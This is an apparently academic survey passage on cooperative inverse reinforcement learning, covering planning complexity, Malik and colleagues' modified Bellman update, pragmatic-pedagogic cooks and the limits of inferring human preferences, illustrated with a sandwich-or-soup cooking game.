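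The human wants either a sandwich, which takes one meat and two breads, or a soup, which takes one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. In each round, the human and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they produce exactly the dish she wants, and 0 otherwise. She cannot name the dish, which models the difficulty people have in specifying what they want. The examples below last two rounds, the minimum needed to prepare the soup's four units. The reward parameter $\theta$ is the dish she wants, and the robot initially assigns probability 0.5 to each dish.

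### The belief as part of the state

Suppose at first that the human cooks as if she were alone. Her behaviour is then a fixed part of the robot's environment, as in the hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues, and the robot faces an ordinary POMDP.

Suppose the robot prepares meat in the first round and the human prepares bread. If she wants a sandwich, the robot should do nothing, because she will add the second portion of bread herself. If she wants soup, it should prepare tomatoes, because she will prepare the other portion. The food on the table is the same in both cases, so the robot must also use its belief about which meal she wants. In Malik and colleagues' example, a person who wants soup starts with any of the three ingredients at random, and a person who wants a sandwich starts with meat or bread. The likelihood of bread is therefore 1/3 for soup and 1/2 for a sandwich, and the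 robot's belief in the sandwich rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Its best action is to do nothing, which will be wrong 40% of the time.

A planner deals with this by treating the table and the belief together as the state of a larger problem. Each robot action can change both, with known probabilities, and the planner can calculate the value of each combination in advance.

This works only if the human's behaviour is fixed. If she reasons about the robot, her best move depends on how it will respond, and its best response depends on why she made the move. Neither policy can then be held fixed while working out the other.

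### Why two players are harder to plan for than one

The general model of such a team is the decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, in which the players share a reward but each acts on their own observations. A CIRL game is a special case. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000, that planning for two or more such players over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer could solve by guessing an exponentially long answer and checking it in exponential time. They provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and any exact method will most likely take doubly exponential time in the worst case, compared with exponential time for a single player's POMDP.

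The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle is to fill a huge square grid with tiles when only certain kinds may be neighbours. In the team version, each of two players learns one position on the grid, but not the other's, and names a tile for it. They avoid a penalty if their two tiles could belong to one valid tiling. For example, if their positions are the same, their tiles must be the same. To avoid the penalty for every pair of positions, the players must agree on a complete tiling beforehand. Each player learns the position one binary digit at a time, so the number of squares can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the game.

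A single player can summarize everything it has seen in one belief, but a team whose members see different things generally cannot, as *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains. Each member also has to consider what the others might have seen, and therefore which policies they might be using, according to *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007). *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) notes that the hardness result also covers nearly optimal plans.

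### An imagined coordinator

The cooking game is much easier than the general case because the players share almost all their information. Both see the table and every move. The only private fact is the dish, which the human knows from the start and which never changes.

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, developed a general way to use shared information. They imagine a coordinator that sees only the information all the players share. Because it cannot see any player's private information, it gives each player a prescription, a rule that specifies an action for whatever the player might privately know. The coordinator is a single decision-maker, and its problem is a POMDP. No actual coordinator is needed, because every player has the shared information and can work out what the coordinator would prescribe.

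Their smallest example shows how much smaller the search becomes. Two players see one shared signal, each also sees one private signal, and all signals and actions have two possible values. Each player has 16 possible strategies, so a search through all pairs has to evaluate 256. The coordinator can treat the two values of the shared signal separately and compare 16 pairs of prescriptions for each, which makes 32 evaluations.

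Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this method to reduce CIRL to a POMDP. The robot has no private information, so the coordinator gives it an action. The human receives a decision rule $\delta^H: \Theta \to A^H$, which gives an action for every $\theta$, such as "tomatoes for soup, bread for a sandwich". The hidden state of the POMDP is the pair $(s,\theta)$, so there are $|S|\cdot|\Theta|$ hidden states. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state must also include each player's private observations, and the number of possible observation histories grows exponentially with the length of the game, whereas the private information in CIRL stays the same size.

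The reduction also explains why the current state and the robot's belief are enough for optimal play. The coordinator, like any POMDP planner, needs only its belief over the hidden states. It can see the table, so it is uncertain only about $\theta$. It has seen exactly what the robot has seen, so it has the same belief about $\theta$ as the robot, and the human can work out that belief too.

Under a decision rule, the likelihood of each human action, given the dish she wants, is either 1 or 0. If the rule is "tomatoes for soup, nothing for a sandwich", the robot can infer which dish she wants from her first move. It learns nothing from that move if the rule is "bread for either dish". The coordinator's choice of rule therefore determines both what the human adds to the meal and how much the robot learns from her.

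The argument depends on the human seeing everything. *Optimally Solving Two-Agent Decentralized POMDPs Under One-Sided Information Sharing* (Xie, Dibangoye and Buffet, 2020) studies teams in which the better-informed player sees everything the other sees and does, but neither player is sure of the state of the world. The less-informed player then needs a probability distribution over the beliefs the better-informed player might hold.

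What the coordinator gains in hidden states it partly loses in actions. There are $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ decision rules for the human, and the coordinator can combine each with any robot action, so it has

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\cdot|A^R|$$

actions to choose from. With three ingredients and the option of doing nothing, each player has four actions. For two recipes the coordinator has $4^2 \times 4 = 64$ actions, and for four recipes it has $4^4 \times 4 = 1{,}024$. Every further recipe multiplies the number by four. Most of the rules are useless, such as "tomatoes for a sandwich, a second meat for soup", but a standard POMDP algorithm still has to consider them.

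### Removing the human's decision rules

Malik and colleagues found a way to plan without listing the decision rules. They modified value iteration, which starts with the last round and works backwards. Its basic step, the Bellman update, calculates the value of acting in a certain way now from the values already calculated for later rounds.

The method builds up conditional plans for the robot. A conditional plan $\sigma = (a^R, v)$ consists of an action $a^R$ to take now and a function $v$ that gives the plan to follow after each possible human action. One example is "make meat, then make tomatoes if the human made tomatoes, and otherwise make bread".

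Each plan has an alpha-vector, a list of what the plan is worth in every state for every $\theta$. The robot does not know $\theta$, so in state $s$ it values the plan at the average over its belief:

$$V_\sigma(s,b) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta).$$

If the human followed a fixed policy $\pi^H$, the standard Bellman update would give the alpha-vector as

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta) = R(s;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{a^H} \pi^H(a^H \mid s,\theta) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R)\,\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s',\theta).$$

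In a CIRL game her policy is not fixed, because it depends on what the robot will do next. But a planner working backwards already knows what the robot will do next. For each human action $a^H$, the plan specifies the robot's later behaviour $v(a^H)$, and the planner has already calculated its alpha-vector. The human knows $\theta$, so the planner can look up what each action is worth to her:

$$Q^H(s,a^H,\sigma;\theta) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R)\,\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s',\theta).$$

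This leaves out the current reward and the discount, which are the same whatever she does. A rational human picks the action with the highest value, and putting that choice into the update gives Malik and colleagues' version:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta) = R(s;\theta) + \gamma \max_{a^H} Q^H(s,a^H,\sigma;\theta).$$

The following table applies this to the example plan at the start of the game, when nothing has been prepared yet. It ignores discounting and assumes that the human also plays the last round as well as she can.

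| Human's first action | Value if she wants a sandwich | Value if she wants soup |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | 1 | 0 |
| Meat | 0 | 0 |
| Tomatoes | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |

For example, if the human wants soup and makes tomatoes, the robot makes the second tomatoes and she adds the bread. If she starts with bread instead, the robot adds another bread and spoils the soup. The highest value in each column is 1, so the alpha-vector is (1, 1) and the plan has value 1 whatever the robot believes. The plan "make bread twice" has the alpha-vector (1, 0), because the human can complete a sandwich by adding meat but can't make soup with two breads. Its value is the probability the robot assigns to the sandwich. After calculating the vectors, the planner picks the plan with the highest value at the robot's current belief.

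The planner can take the maximum separately for each dish and still find the best decision rule. A plan fixes the robot's response to each human action, and this response cannot depend on $\theta$, which the robot does not know. The human's best action when she wants a sandwich therefore does not depend on what she would do if she wanted soup. With four recipes, the planner compares four actions for each recipe, 16 values in all, instead of listing the 256 rules. This leaves only the robot's action to choose, so the planner has $|A^R| = 4$ actions where the coordinator had 1,024.

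Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal and that the modified update reduces the time and memory needed for each step of value iteration by a factor of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$. These reductions multiply over several rounds. With two recipes, the coordinator has 64 plans for the last round. A two-round plan consists of a first action and a last-round plan for each of the four possible human actions, so there are $64 \times 64^4$, or about 1.07 billion, before the algorithm discards any. With the modified update, there are $4 \times 4^4 = 1{,}024$.

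### Allowing for human mistakes

The coordinator's solution is optimal only if the human carries out her decision rule perfectly. The modified update can drop this assumption, because it needs only the probability of each human action, given what the actions are worth to her. Malik and colleagues replace the maximum with an average:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta) = R(s;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{a^H} \pi^H\!\left(a^H \mid Q^H\right) Q^H(s,a^H,\sigma;\theta).$$

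The exponential human model is one possible choice for $\pi^H$. Suppose $\beta = 2$ and the human makes mistakes only in the first round. Under the example plan, she makes a good first move with probability 0.88 if she wants a sandwich and 0.71 if she wants soup. The probability is higher for the sandwich because two of her four actions lead to it. The plan is now worth about 0.80 at the initial belief, down from 1. This calculation takes no longer than the one for a perfect human.

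The human in this version can make mistakes, but the values that guide her actions still account for the robot's later responses. She understands the robot's plan, unlike the human at the start of this section, who cooks as if she were alone.

### How much time the update saves

Malik and colleagues compared the two forms of exact value iteration on two-ingredient games in which each player has three actions. Both methods look for the same optimal policy, so they differ only in the time and memory they need.

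| Recipes | Coordinator's actions | Time with standard update | Time with modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | Out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster than the standard one. With more than three, the standard method ran out of memory on a computer with 16 GB. The modified update's time grows slowly as recipes are added, because each one lengthens the alpha-vectors but does not increase the number of robot plans.

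Adding ingredients made planning harder for both methods, because a conditional plan needs a response to every human action. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. There are 81 two-round plans when each player has three actions, 1,024 when each has four, and about 5.8 million when each has seven. With the modified update, the number of plans no longer grows exponentially with the number of recipes, but it still grows with the number of human actions.

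For larger games, Malik and colleagues adapted two approximate algorithms. One of them, point-based value iteration, reduces computation by planning only for a sample of beliefs. They proved that its error stays within a bound that shrinks as the sample covers the reachable beliefs more densely. With an hour of computing time in games with three and four ingredients, the standard and adapted versions both reached the maximum value of 0.9025, which is a reward of 1 discounted by a factor of 0.95 for each of two rounds. With five ingredients, the standard version found only a plan worth 0, while the adapted version still reached 0.9025, as it did with six and seven.

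The other algorithm, POMCP, is a Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by simulating many games. The standard version chooses among all the coordinator's actions at every simulated move. The adapted version draws a dish at random for each simulated game and keeps a running estimate of the value of each human action for each dish. The simulated human chooses according to these estimates, which approach the true values as the number of games grows.

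With four recipes, four ingredients and 30,000 simulations, the adapted search achieved an average value of 0.631, compared with 0.429 for standard POMCP and 0.511 for FV-POMCP, a tree search designed for teams whose members can see each other's actions. The results varied around these averages by 0.221, 0.183 and 0.124 respectively, so the lead over FV-POMCP is less certain than the gains in the exact experiments. In games with two recipes and six or seven ingredients, only the adapted search solved the problem within 30,000 simulations. One of the games that Malik and colleagues solved had about $10^{10}$ states.

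The adapted search also did better in another test, where a human and a Mars rover took turns steering the rover around a five-by-five grid to collect rocks. Only the human knew how much each kind of rock was worth. The other two searches ran out of memory almost immediately if the rover could take more than one step per turn, while the adapted search found the optimal policy for two steps each within two hours. These worlds are still very small, and later researchers used neural networks for larger ones.

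### Waiting to signal a sandwich

Malik and colleagues describe an exact solution for the sandwich and the soup, in which both players act optimally. The robot starts by making meat, which both dishes need. If the human wants soup, she makes tomatoes in the same round, since no sandwich contains them. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing.

Someone cooking alone would gain nothing by waiting, but here it lets the robot infer that the human wants a sandwich, because the robot knows she would have made tomatoes if she had wanted soup. Its belief in the sandwich rises from 0.5 to 1, and in the second round each player makes one bread. Waiting doesn't slow them down, because they have four moves in total and a sandwich has only three parts. One of them has to skip a move at some point, and she skips hers when it is most informative.

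Malik and colleagues compared this with standard IRL, which leaves the robot unsure which dish to make after the first round, so it sometimes helps with the wrong one. In their tests with three ingredients and different numbers of recipes, the optimal CIRL players made the right dish every time, while the IRL players failed in up to half the games.

With only these two recipes, however, the players could also succeed without any signal. Both dishes contain one meat and one bread, so the robot could make meat and then bread whatever the human did, leaving her two moves to finish either dish. Starting with bread would also work as a signal for the sandwich, as the table of values shows. The game therefore has several optimal solutions, including the one in which she waits. The IRL players fail because the human takes no account of the robot, not because the game requires an agreed signal.

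The robot has to find out what the user wants when the recipes have less in common. If the soup needed one meat, three tomatoes and no bread, the robot would still start by adding meat, but then it would have to add tomatoes for soup, and add bread or do nothing for a sandwich. No fixed sequence of robot actions would work for both dishes, so the user's first move would have to show the robot which one she wants.

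### What remains hard

The modified update makes CIRL about as hard to solve as an ordinary POMDP whose actions are the robot's own. This is an exponential saving, but POMDPs are intractable in general, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) still describes planning over beliefs as too slow for a robot to do while working with someone.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that even when the human makes one move and the robot gives one response, it is NP-hard to find a pair of policies guaranteed to get more than $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible reward. In the games they use for the proof, the human's move only serves as a signal. If she has $k$ signals, the robot can use at most $k$ different responses, so the players want the set of responses that satisfies as many of her possible preferences as possible. This is the maximum coverage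 problem, which was already known to be hard to approximate beyond the same 63%. They also give an algorithm that relies on the same idea as the modified update. It searches only over the robot's policies, pairs each one with the human's best response to it, and over many rounds gets at least about 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair would have gotten.

Faster planning does not help if the human doesn't act as the robot's plan expects. Suppose the robot follows the example plan, and a person who wants soup starts with bread, which is sensible because soup needs bread. The robot treats any first move other than tomatoes as a request for a sandwich, so it adds a second bread, and soup can no longer be made. Soup also becomes impossible if she spends the first round deciding what to make, because the robot adds bread and she has only one move left to add two tomatoes.

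Hadfield-Menell shows how large such losses can be when the person is still learning what the options are worth, as in the work of Chan and colleagues. If the person uses their choices purely as signals, the two can learn as fast as possible when the robot decodes those signals correctly, but they can do arbitrarily badly when it doesn't.

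## A noisy cook who teaches: interpreting actions as signals

A robot can spoil a meal by planning for the wrong kind of cook. A year before Malik and colleagues published their planner, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* proposed a solution for a human who makes mistakes but also considers what the robot will learn from her actions. Fisac and colleagues call this human pedagogic. A pragmatic robot interprets her actions knowing that she takes its beliefs into account, whereas a literal robot interprets them as if she ignored its beliefs.

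Fisac and colleagues adapted the idea from research on how people teach each other. In the original model, a teacher picks examples that will lead a learner to the right belief, and the learner knows this. The cook, by contrast, wants her meal, and she informs the robot only because a well-informed robot is more helpful.

### Four linked equations

In this version of the game, the human sees the robot's action in each round before she chooses her own, because people can usually predict what a robot is about to do from its first movements. Let $Q(s,b,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ be the total reward the team can expect if the human wants $\theta$, the robot's belief is $b$, and the players now take actions $a^H$ and $a^R$ in state $s$. The human follows the exponential model, but the values that guide her now depend on the robot's belief:

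$$\pi^H(a^H \mid s,b,a^R;\theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,b,a^H,a^R;\theta)\big).$$

The robot uses these probabilities as its likelihood and updates its belief by Bayes' theorem:

$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi^H(a^H \mid s,b,a^R;\theta)\;b(\theta).$$

It chooses the action with the highest expected value, averaging over what the human may want and what she may do:

$$\pi^R(s,b) = \arg\max_{a^R} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta) \sum_{a^H} \pi^H(a^H \mid s,b,a^R;\theta)\;Q(s,b,a^H,a^R;\theta).$$

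Finally, the value of a pair of actions is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next round, which starts from the new state $s'$ and the new belief $b'$:

$$Q(s,b,a^H,a^R;\theta) = \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R)\,V(s',b';\theta) \;+\; R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta).$$

Here $V(s',b';\theta)$ is the average of $Q$ in the next round, when the robot acts on its new belief and the human, who may make a mistake, chooses according to the first equation.

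These equations are circular. For example, the value of waiting depends on what the robot will do after the human waits, which depends on what the robot infers from her waiting. That inference depends on how likely she is to wait given each dish she might want, which depends on the value of waiting.

Fisac and colleagues resolve this by working backwards from the end of the game, as value iteration does. In the last round, nothing the robot learns can affect the meal, so $Q$ is the immediate reward. One round earlier, the planner has already computed the value of every combination of state and belief in the last round, so it only has to find a fixed point, where the current round's action values and updated beliefs agree with each other. The method assumes that the human can work out the robot's belief and treats errors in her estimate as part of the noise in her choices.

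### Soup or salad

In one example, the human wants soup but the robot initially believes she wants salad. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped tomatoes, toasted bread and chopped spinach. Both can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast. In the second turn, the human waits instead of chopping spinach. A pragmatic robot infers she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to confirm the robot's belief. A literal robot sees the same actions, continues to believe she wants salad and fails to make the soup.

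In a simplified example, the tomatoes are chopped, the bread is toasted, and two moves remain, the human's and then the robot's. The human can chop spinach, which finishes a salad and rules out soup, or she can wait. The robot can then purée the tomatoes, chop spinach or do nothing. It assigns a probability of 0.2 to the human wanting soup, a correct meal is worth 1, and $\beta = 5$.

The literal robot assumes that the user acts as though it already knew what she wanted. If she wanted salad, she could chop the spinach or leave it to the robot, so she would wait half the time. If she wanted soup, she would almost always wait. Seeing her wait therefore raises the probability the robot assigns to soup only to 0.33, so it chops spinach.

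The pragmatic robot has to find an interpretation that is consistent with its own response. There are two:

| Robot's response to waiting | Chance she waits if she wants soup | Chance she waits if she wants salad | Belief in soup after she waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purée the tomatoes | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.97 |
| Chop spinach | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

If the robot purées the tomatoes after she waits, she won't get a salad by waiting, so hardly anyone who wanted salad would wait. Waiting is then strong evidence for soup, and puréeing is the right response. But suppose the robot always chops spinach. Then she gets a salad whatever she does, so she chooses at random and waiting is no evidence of what she wants. The belief stays at 0.2, and chopping spinach is the right response to that belief.

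The first solution produces the right meal 99% of the time and the second 80%, so a planner that compares them will choose the first. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that a game may have several solutions, as with the codes in the office game. They suggest that people tend to converge on the most obvious one, and that robots will need to do the same.

The signal is also useful only if its sender is fairly reliable. In the first solution, waiting multiplies the odds of soup by $e^\beta$. The odds start at 1 to 4, so waiting makes soup the more probable dish only if $\beta$ is above about 1.4. With $\beta = 1$, waiting would raise the robot's belief in soup to only 0.40, so the robot does better to ignore the signal and make salad.

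### Success with imperfect humans

Fisac and colleagues computed how often the two players would make the right dish with four recipes that the robot initially thought equally likely. In the row for ordinary IRL, the human acts as an expert and ignores the robot's inferences.

| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfect human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| CIRL | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

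At $\beta = 1$, the human is only 2.7 times as likely to take an action that guarantees the meal as one that rules it out, and CIRL and IRL both do badly. At $\beta = 2.5$, the ratio is about 12, and CIRL does about as well as IRL with a perfect human. At $\beta = 5$, the ratio is about 148, and CIRL does much better than IRL with a perfect human.

Both players change between the two rows, so the table does not show whether the human's teaching or the robot's interpretation makes the difference. Malik and colleagues later separated the two effects by pairing each of four simulated humans with each of four robots, in a game with three ingredients and four recipes. Each robot had been trained to expect one of the humans. The numbers are the proportion of games in which the team made the right dish.

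| Actual human | Robot expects perfect teacher | Robot expects noisy teacher | Robot expects perfect non-teacher | Robot expects noisy non-teacher | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Noisy teacher | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Perfect non-teacher | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Noisy non-teacher | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

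Most of the benefit comes from the human. On average, teaching raises the success rate from 70% to 94% if she is perfect and from 41% to 91% if she is noisy. Three of the four robots do almost equally well with a teacher, including one that expects a perfect human who does not teach. Only the robot that expects a noisy human who does not teach wastes many of her signals. Small differences in the table probably mean little. For example, when the human is perfect and does not teach, the robot that expects such a human scores 0.70 and one that expects a teacher scores 0.74, although the robot with the correct model should do at least as well on average.

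Malik and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten kinds of human behaviour, each with and without teaching. Some of these humans picked a random action 1% or 10% of the time, and some liked to wait, earning 0.25 each time. Teams again did better when the human taught, and the human's flaws then did less harm.

These simulated teachers follow the CIRL solution, which real people have never seen. In a pilot study, 12 people cooked with a virtual robot trained with CIRL and one trained with IRL. The researchers told them that the first was a "student" that expected to be taught and the second an "observer". Across all games, the CIRL robot's advantage was not statistically significant ($p = 0.08$). The CIRL robot was clearly more successful with five recipes, but not with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both robots,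 and one described choosing ingredients to rule out wrong recipes as fast as possible. This is some evidence that people teach without special instructions, but the group was small, ten of the 12 had a technical background, and each game lasted only two rounds.

### When the robot expects the wrong kind of mistake

The exponential model allows for mistakes, but it assumes that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Suppose the cook in the soup-or-salad ending is distracted 30% of the time and then waits regardless of which dish she wants. Otherwise she behaves as the pragmatic robot expects. When she waits, the robot raises its probability that she wants soup to 0.97, but the correct probability is 0.45. The robot purées the tomatoes and is more likely than not to ruin a salad. Its interpretation of waiting leads to the wrong choice if she is distracted more than about 24% of the time.

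Malik and colleagues' humans who liked to wait were less of a problem because, unlike the distracted cook, they weighed the 0.25 against a meal worth 1. They would usually stop waiting if it meant losing the meal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mention a wider dispute about whether a robot should assume it is being taught at all.

People who plan only a few steps ahead cause a similar problem for a literal robot. Chan and colleagues describe someone on a grid who goes to a nearby reward because a larger one is beyond their planning horizon. A robot that assumes the person plans far ahead but chooses somewhat noisily concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more to them.

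A designer could try to deal with such errors by choosing a suitable $\beta$. Most Bayesian IRL methods still require the designer to set it, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which tested the effect of setting it wrongly. The paper simulated demonstrators ranging from random to expert, using four values of $\beta$, and ran its algorithm on each one with all four values. As the number of demonstrations grew, $\beta$ explained more of the variation in the results, so more data did not make the choice less important.

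The robot could instead learn $\beta$ along with the reward. But behaviour depends only on the product of the two, so a rational player in a low-stakes game behaves exactly like an erratic player in a high-stakes one, as *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) explains. In the kitchen, though, the right meal is worth 1 by definition, so the robot could estimate $\beta$ from how often the cook makes mistakes.

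Recent methods also let $\beta$ vary. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) fits $\beta$ to a person before inferring the reward, and applies this method even to simulated people with systematic biases. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) gives each human judgement its own $\beta$, which is lower when the judgement is likely to be unreliable. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a separate $\beta$ for each feature of the task, because a demonstrator may pay attention to some features and neglect others. When the robot asks for a new demonstration that targets a neglected feature, it assumes that the person's attention has changed but their reward function hasn't. These methods give less weight to weak evidence, but lowering $\beta$ would not let the robot infer that the distracted cook's mistakes all go in one direction.

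### Separating what people want from how they choose

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a robot can't learn the whole human model, including every bias, from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where the reward function $R$ is what the person wants. The planner $p$ turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's rationality and biases. The robot sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it knows this policy perfectly, so further observation can't help.

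For any reward function whatever, some planner produces the observed policy. The proof takes one line: let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ regardless of the reward. Suppose a robot has learned exactly how a cook behaves in every situation. At least four explanations fit:

- She wants her meal and chooses fairly well.
- She wants to avoid that meal and chooses badly, to the same degree.
- She wants nothing, and follows a fixed routine.
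- She values each action she takes for its own sake, and never looks ahead.

All four predict the same behaviour in every kitchen, but the right help depends on which is true. A robot acting on the first would make her dinner, while one acting on the second would spoil it. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever the robot does, its regret under one of the possible reward functions is at least half the maximum possible.

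In other areas of science, people choose the simplest of the theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any such program also generates the policy, and a program for the policy needs only a few more lines to become the third or fourth explanation. Those two explanations are therefore almost as short as the shortest possible one. The second explanation is about as long as the first, since it only reverses the sign of the reward and has the planner reverse it back.

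They also argue that the first explanation is much longer than the simplest ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this step as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. An explanation can be very complicated and still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour. The argument may also apply too widely, because one could construct similar rivals to any theory in physics, with "laws" that list everything that happens.

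The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss. A preference for short programs might favour the true explanation over it by a few bits, which gives modest odds that no observation can improve. A physicist who only wants to predict events may not care which of two equivalent theories is true, but an assistant needs to know which part of the cook's behaviour to serve and which part to correct.

CIRL is still possible despite the theorem, because the robot's likelihood is itself an assumption about the planner. Fisac and colleagues' solution assumes that people favour actions that serve their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone can't establish them. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong, so people must share such assumptions.

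### Learning the planner from known goals

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for the weakest assumptions that would make the problem solvable. In their example of what can go wrong, a student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A robot that attributes this behaviour to a preference for immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

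Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough by itself, since someone who always chose the worst action for the opposite goals would also be consistent. They therefore also assume either that the robot knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In the first case, a neural network uses the tasks with known goals to learn how the person plans, then infers what the person wants in the others.

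Learning how the human plans could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and its errors outweighed the benefit of learning, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the human did better.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to map behaviour directly to a reward function, without the planner. The training examples pair behaviour with known rewards. On Shah and colleagues' benchmark, the method recovered nearly all the available reward for all six kinds of biased demonstrator, with and without added noise. In another test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrator only reached towards the goal and never touched the object. The arm trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, where 1 means reaching the goal exactly. One trained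 on the true reward scored 0.90, and methods that imitate the demonstrator scored 0 or less.

These results do not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the known rewards provide the information that behaviour lacks. Schwarzer and colleagues used 1,280 training tasks in the arm experiments, with rewards taken from a simulator. Labels like these are much harder to get for what people want in their own kitchens. The method also requires people to behave the same way after training as during it.

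### How accurate the human model has to be

If nobody can write down a perfect human model, the next best thing would be a guarantee that a nearly correct one is good enough. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the assumption of perfect choice tolerates no error, whereas the exponential model tolerates many kinds. As Schwarzer and colleagues summarise the result, with enough data the exponential model leads to the right policies as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. A cook who is distracted 30% of the time still meets this condition, so a robot that watched her cook alone many times could still learn what she likes. The robot in the soup-or-salad ending has much less data, because it has to act after seeing her wait once.

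Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, a human model can be arbitrarily close to the truth for every state and every reward and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof changes the human's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

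The encouraging result excludes such cases by assuming that the probability of an action changes smoothly with the reward parameters. Roughly, once an action starts to become less attractive as a parameter rises, it must not become more attractive again later. Under this assumption,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D.$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred parameter and $\theta^*$ the true one. $D$ measures how far the model's action probabilities are from the person's, averaged over the states the person visits, and the constant $c$ is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Halving the model's error therefore halves the bound. Small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward, both in simulations with biased demonstrators and with data from people playing a spacecraft-landing game. But Hong and colleagues assume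 that the correct human model would identify the reward uniquely. Their result supports refining a model that is roughly right, but it does not help anyone choose between the four explanations of the cook.

Better predictions do not settle that choice either. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inferred people's rewards together with how far ahead they plan, which could change from moment to moment. Compared with a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight, their method raised the proportion of actions predicted correctly from 55% to 65% for 52 people crossing a simulated road, and from 63% to 72% for 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. The two methods learned consistent rewards, so the improvement seems to come mainly from a better account of how people plan.

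A model can have the wrong rewards even if it predicts behaviour perfectly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which treats the problem as economists do, shows that some incorrect reward functions produce the right behaviour only as long as actions have their usual consequences. The predictions can fail if those consequences change, and an assistant changes them as soon as it starts to help.

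People may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer that watches such a person without seeing their rewards. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss shrinks towards zero, it can do almost as well as the person by treating their latest choice as the best one. But no method can guarantee that the observer will learn how much better that choice is than the others, because the person may stop trying them. The observer can learn this if the person's choices settle into the exponential pattern with a known $\beta$, because the person then keeps choosing each of the less attractive options at a rate that depends on its value.

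Unlike the people in all these studies of learned or imperfect human models, the pedagogic cook acts differently depending on what the robot believes. She asks a pragmatic robot for soup by waiting, but has no reason to prefer waiting if the robot always chops spinach. Data on her behaviour with one robot may therefore be a poor guide to what her actions mean with another.

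## When each side must estimate the other's beliefs

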